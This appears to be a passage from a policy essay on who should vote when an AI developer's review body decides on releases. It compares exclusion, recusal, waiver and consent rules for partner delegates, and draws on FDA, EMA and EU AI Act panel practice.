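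A better test would be based on the decision under review. Officials could ask how much the partner would lose if this release were delayed by three months, and who at the partner is responsible for that amount. If the delegate reports to that person, the percentage hardly matters.

### One release decision under five rules

Suppose a developer has built a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Its review body has five independent members and one delegate from the cloud provider that hosts the model. They must decide whether the safeguards will keep criminals from using it. The body can halt the release only if a majority of those voting want to hold it. Three independent members want six more weeks of tests. The other two are satisfied, and so is the delegate, whose employer plans to sell the model to its business customers.

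If the developer excludes partners, the independent members vote three to two to hold the model. But the body never hears from the people who will run the model's servers, so it may misjudge how well they can spot misuse.

If the delegate has a seat but no vote, like the FDA's industry representative, they can question the developer's staff and argue for release. The vote is still 3–2 for holding the model, as long as the delegate changes nobody's mind.

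Recusing a partner's delegate from reviews of models the partner will sell has the same effect here as excluding the delegate. The two rules would differ for a model the partner did not sell, because a delegate under the recusal rule could vote on it. But the delegate may have a conflict there too. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider, so Microsoft's delegate could review a model that mainly brought business to Amazon and would have a commercial reason to find fault with it. The recusal rule should therefore also cover models that compete with what the partner sells, much as the EMA keeps a trial investigator away from other medicines for the same condition.

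Under a published waiver, the developer discloses the provider's interest and lets the delegate vote. The result is 3–3, and without a majority for holding the model, the developer releases it. Most of the independent members wanted to wait, and they would have prevailed without the delegate's vote.

Two features of the FDA's waiver would be hard for an AI developer to reproduce. The FDA grants waivers to people who depend on it only for the committee seat, while a developer would be granting them to the company that supplies its money or its computers. The FDA must also publish a waiver before the meeting. A developer that did the same would reveal to its competitors that a release was near, so it would probably want to publish afterwards, too late for anyone to object.

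Under required consent, a release needs both a majority of the independent members and the partner's agreement. The independent members vote 3–2 to hold the model, so the delegate's approval cannot release it.

The table adds a second case, in which the independent members favour release 3–2 and the delegate wants a delay, perhaps because the provider has a competing model nearly ready. It also splits the waiver rule in two, because the result of a tie depends on what the body is voting on.

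| Rule | Independent members 3–2 for holding, delegate for release | Independent members 3–2 for release, delegate for holding |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Held | Released |
| Seat without a vote | Held | Released |
| Recusal from models the partner sells or competes with | Held | Released |
| Published waiver, majority needed to hold | Released | Released |
| Published waiver, majority needed to release | Held | Held |
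| Required consent | Held | Held |

The tie rule matters as much as the partner's vote. Suppose a review body has five independent members, each equally likely to favour release or delay. Without the partner's delegate, the model has a 50% chance of release. Adding a delegate who always votes for release raises that to 81% if the body needs a majority to hold the model, because at least four of the five independent members must then vote to stop it. If the body needs a majority to release the model, the chance stays at 50%, because the delegate's vote only turns a 2–3 defeat into a tie, which still fails.

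That second result is fragile. If one independent member is away and the other four split evenly, the delegate's vote approves the release 3–2. If an investor and the cloud provider both have seats, their two delegates can join two independent members and outvote the other three. A developer that wants partners to vote should at least also require a majority of the independent members. This comes close to required consent, but without the partner's veto.

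A partner with a right of consent can only block a release, but it can still abuse that power. A cloud provider could delay a rival's product for commercial reasons, or let the developer know that it would consent more readily if the developer signed a longer hosting contract, and the other members might never find out.

The partner's veto over releases should also not cover withdrawals or safety fixes. If the independent members want to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, a partner whose consent is required could keep it on the market. The partner could also block a new version that repairs a safety fault. A contract that gives a partner the right to approve "changes in deployment" could grant both powers without anyone intending it.

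### Influence without a vote

None of the voting rules controls what the delegate says. If the delegate persuades one of the three cautious members, the independent vote becomes 3–2 for release, and the model is released under any rule that lets the delegate attend the discussion, including required consent.

A delegate's arguments may affect the outcome more than a single vote would. Suppose they raise the chance that each of five independent members favours release from 50% to 55%. The chance that at least three of the five favour it then rises from 50% to 59%. Replacing a neutral sixth member with a voting delegate who has a 60% chance of favouring release raises the chance of release by only about three points, even when the body needs a majority to hold the model.

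Nobody has measured how persuasive a partner's delegate is, so the five-point shift is an assumption. The comparison does show that taking away a delegate's vote does little to limit their influence if they are the best-informed person present. Drug committees have the same weakness, but an FDA committee member can check an industry representative's claims against briefing papers written by the agency's own scientists. The independent members of a company's review body may have only the developer's papers and the partner's opinion of them.

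The body could reduce the partner's influence by hearing from it first and then deliberating without it, as the EMA does with expert witnesses. It could also ask for written answers, so that members can return to a claim after someone has had time to test it.

### What partners know

The best argument for giving partners a seat is that they know things independent reviewers do not. A cloud provider may notice one customer opening hundreds of accounts to get round a limit, or know that its monitoring system falls behind when traffic doubles. A reviewer who has read every test result may still not know whether the safeguard works under heavy traffic. Cooper and Golec found a drop in expertise on drug committees, which gives this argument some support.

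A committee can weigh an expert's knowledge against their bias separately for each question. If a provider's engineer is 15 points more likely than a substitute to judge correctly whether the monitoring will catch criminals, and the commercial tie adds nine points to the engineer's chance of voting yes, excluding the engineer does not reduce expected harm. The same engineer is probably no better than an independent biologist at judging whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, so on that question only the bias remains. A single vote on whether to release the model combines the two questions and gives the engineer equal say on both.

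The review body can get most of the benefit by asking the engineer to testify about monitoring, because a witness can explain how a system works without having a vote.

Partners can also act as a second check on the developer. A chief executive who wants to skip a review has to deceive or persuade people at two companies, and the partner's staff do not depend on the chief executive for their jobs. If Mira Murati's account of Sam Altman's false assurance is right, a rule requiring Microsoft's written consent would have made it harder to act on that assurance, because someone at Microsoft would have expected a review first.

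A second company's review is most useful when the two companies want different things. Microsoft and OpenAI both profited from early releases, and Microsoft had not been especially cautious. It told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and that the lessons had informed its work on the new Bing. Users in India appear to have encountered hostile responses from the chatbot months before a *New York Times* columnist's conversation with it made headlines in February 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft had unusually good information about how the public would experience the product and launched it anyway. A reviewer with nothing to gain from the launch would have made better use of that information.

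This suggests separating the duty to share information from the right to a seat. A developer could require every company that hosts or tests its models to hand over complaints and test results, whether or not it takes part in the decision.

### Which rule would have stopped the India test

None of the five rules would have stopped the India test, because they govern who may vote and Microsoft went ahead without waiting for a vote.

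Required consent comes closest, but in the worked case the developer needs the partner's agreement to release, whereas in India the partner would have needed the review body's agreement to deploy, with some way to enforce that requirement. OpenAI could have kept the model from Microsoft's product teams until the board had approved it. A provider's engineers need access to run the servers, but its search engine developers do not, and the provider can keep the two groups apart. If the review body, and not only the companies' managers, had received an automatic log of every product that used the model, it would have learned of the test within days.

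A contractual penalty, such as losing early access to the next model, would work better against a partner that depends on the developer than against one that owns a large part of the developer and rents it computers. In 2022, for example, OpenAI would have found it very hard to punish Microsoft.

The rule should let partners run early trials that the review body has approved, with users who know what they are testing, if the partners give the body the results before the wider launch. An outright ban would go too far, because small trials with real users can uncover problems that laboratory tests miss. The complaints from India were the kind of evidence a review body needs.

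### Conflict rules that already cover AI reviewers

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The panel does not approve releases, but it can warn the office about serious risks and help it judge how to test and classify models.

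European Commission staff recruited a panel of 60 experts, who serve for two years in a personal capacity. Most work at universities, and the rest at public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. The Commission's ability to fill 60 seats is some evidence against the claim that every competent reviewer works for the industry, although an academic may know little about running a model for millions of customers. In October 2026 the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on models that had escaped human control, model monitoring, and AI that improves itself.

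The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars scientific panel experts, throughout their term, from working for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. This is much broader than the FDA's practice of screening for each meeting, because it covers all providers, not only the one under review. Experts must also declare anything that could reasonably make them look biased, including their close family's interests. The AI Act itself forbids them to take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

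A Microsoft delegate would fail both tests. Microsoft sells its own AI systems, so its employees would be barred regardless of its stake in OpenAI. A delegate who votes as Microsoft directs would also be taking instructions. The same would be true of Amazon and Google employees.

The draft EU regulation required experts to have no conflicts of interest, but the final version narrowed this to independence from model providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). A venture capital firm that owns part of an AI developer but sells no AI products is not a provider, so the automatic bar does not obviously apply to its employees. They would have to declare the connection, and officials would decide what to do about it. It seems that investors who back only one developer should face the stricter rule, since they have no competing products to make them hesitate about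 a release.

The declaration form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asks about jobs, consulting, advisory boards and research support over the past five years. This is a clear improvement on the FDA form, which doesn't say how far back members should go. Applicants must also list any current investment in a company with an interest in the panel's field if it is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5% of the votes. These thresholds decide only what an applicant must report, unlike the FDA's $15,000 limit, which decides who needs a waiver.

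If officials find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the person or appoint them with restrictions, such as leaving certain meetings, not drafting an opinion, or abstaining from discussion and votes. These options resemble the EMA's graded roles, but the call has no table matching each interest to a restriction, so two officials could treat the same shareholding differently. The Commission publishes each expert's declaration and CV, but the regulation's list of documents to publish does not include the restrictions. The public may therefore know that an expert has a tie without knowing whether the expert took part in the relevant discussion.

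A formal warning to the AI Office needs a simple majority of members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled, so one expert with a conflict of interest will rarely decide the vote. But the Commission can assign each task to one lead expert and two contributors, who do most of the work and shape what the others read. A conflict matters far more among these three, and the regulation requires officials to consider conflicts when choosing them.

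The European Commission also hears from industry outside its panel of independent experts. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) describes an Advisory Forum of 174 members from universities, civil society and companies, which the Commission announced on the same day as the panel. Developers and investors also have an expert forum on advanced AI, whose stated purpose includes competitiveness, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. The panel can hold a hearing with companies if at least three members ask for one, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A developer's review body could copy this hearing procedure almost unchanged. It would hear its cloud provider on monitoring, record that it had done so, and then decide without the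 provider present.

Section 208 covers US government staff who evaluate AI models, as it does FDA committee members. It can require an evaluator who owns shares in a developer to step aside, and Paul Christiano's recusal from his government work on model evaluations shows that the office takes such conflicts seriously. The law does not apply to a developer's own review body, so Christiano's role on OpenAI's safety committee depends on the company's agreements and policies.

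Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI backed government-led tests of AI models in May 2026, according to UC Today's *The New Standard*. Such tests, like OpenAI's embedded assessments, could give a review body evidence from people who do not profit from the release. But government testers have interests too, because a government may be a large customer for the same models and may want its own country's companies to win. A developer could also comply with all of these measures and still give its cloud provider a vote on the release.
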